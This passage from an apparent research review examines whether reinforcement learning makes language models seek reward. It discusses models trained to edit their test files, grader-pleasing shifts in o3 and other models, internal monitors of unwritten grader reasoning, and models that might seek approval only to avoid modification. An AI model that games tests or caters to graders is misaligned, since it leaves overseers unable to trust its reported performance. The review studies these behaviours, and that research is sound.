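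The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. The evidence comes from a single run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. Training a model on documents creates a new model, which might differ from the original in unintended ways. Possibly some other authority, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, would have had more influence than the grader.

### Reward hackers, other models and a failed replication

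The two models that had learned to edit their test files provided an independent check, because Redwood Research had trained them without this experiment in mind. On short programming problems, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that hacked its tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5.

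The documents said nothing about editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why these models catered more to the grader's taste in programming style. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating seems to have produced a broader tendency to please the grader. This is the best evidence so far of a link between editing tests and pleasing the grader, but it does not show that models that try to please the grader will go on to edit their tests.

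Anthropic has looked for the same tendency inside its models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This supports the claim that thinking about grading helped the model score well, without relying on documents or the model's own explanations. It doesn't show whether the model used that thinking to cheat or just to work out what a task required.

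*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. The result comes from one person's course project and is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a failure on a new model might mean only that the setup was wrong. Olmo's training might also have been too short, or its tasks too uniform, to produce the effect. A single run of o3 can't establish that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward, and the Olmo result is a reason to doubt that it always does.

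### Why varied training might favour pleasing the grader

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses why some traits become more common in training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures on a trait, and tests it on several models and training setups. The hypothesis that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely comes from the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, described earlier.

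A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. If the developer uses them all on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task has up to 10,000 chances to be rewarded and improved. If the developer splits them evenly across 100 kinds of task, each trick that works on only one kind has at most 100 chances. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every task, so it still has up to 10,000.

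Other habits besides asking what the grader wants also carry over between tasks. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic works across many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is presumably true of careful reading and checking one's work. Varied training should therefore favour general skills of every kind, and reward seeking has an extra advantage only where guessing what the grader wants scores better than doing the task. Another reader thought that if a model still needs the skills specific to each task, improving those skills might be easier than reasoning about the grader as well.

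The o3 results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't test it, because later checkpoints have had both more practice and more exposure to different tasks. A proper test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then compare how strongly each copy follows its grader.

### What the training text supplies

A model might also please its grader because it is imitating the reward-chasing AIs described in its training text, as Turner suggested. Imitation alone can't explain why the late o3 checkpoint was so much more sensitive than the early one, because both were trained on the same text before the run. It also doesn't easily explain the reward hackers, which differ from the original models only in their later training.

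The text could still have supplied the behaviour that reinforcement learning then strengthened, so the explanations from imitation and from reward can both be right. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting state affects later training, now focuses on what it calls the pre-RL alignment checkpoint, the dispositions a model has when heavy reinforcement learning starts. Turner's proposed test on a model that has never read about AI could help separate the two explanations, provided the rewards stayed the same.

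It is also uncertain what kind of motive a model has. Many people who read o3's reasoning at the end of its capabilities training concluded that it just wanted reward in the current episode, and found this fairly reassuring. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disputed that conclusion. Redwood Research distinguishes a model that wants reward for a whole episode from one that wants it for an individual action, and expects real models to be mixtures. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might also want approval only to protect some other aim, for instance to avoid modification. Such a model would stop pleasing its graders once they could no longer affect that aim.

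Puria (2026) argues in *Puria's Shortform* that when training rewards an action, it strengthens both the skill and whichever motive led to the action, at the expense of other motives that might have operated in the same situation. Developers who reward honest answers could therefore be strengthening either honesty or the habit of asking whether the grader wants honesty.

There is evidence that reinforcement learning can spread good behaviour as well as bad. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a broader training run. The resulting model was more truthful and more open to correction, and it did better on dozens of other evaluations, including tests for reward hacking and deception that were not used in training. These gains appeared even when all the extra training came from a single subject area. The trained models were also harder to push towards harmful behaviour.

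This counts against the simple claim that more reinforcement learning means more manipulation of feedback. It is less clear what this shows about the model's motives, because a model that had become good at guessing what evaluators want would also do better on tests it had never seen. Such guessing could also explain resistance to pressure, but less easily. To help separate these explanations, researchers could use Højmark's method to teach one copy of the improved model that graders reward honesty and another that they do not, then see whether both stay honest.
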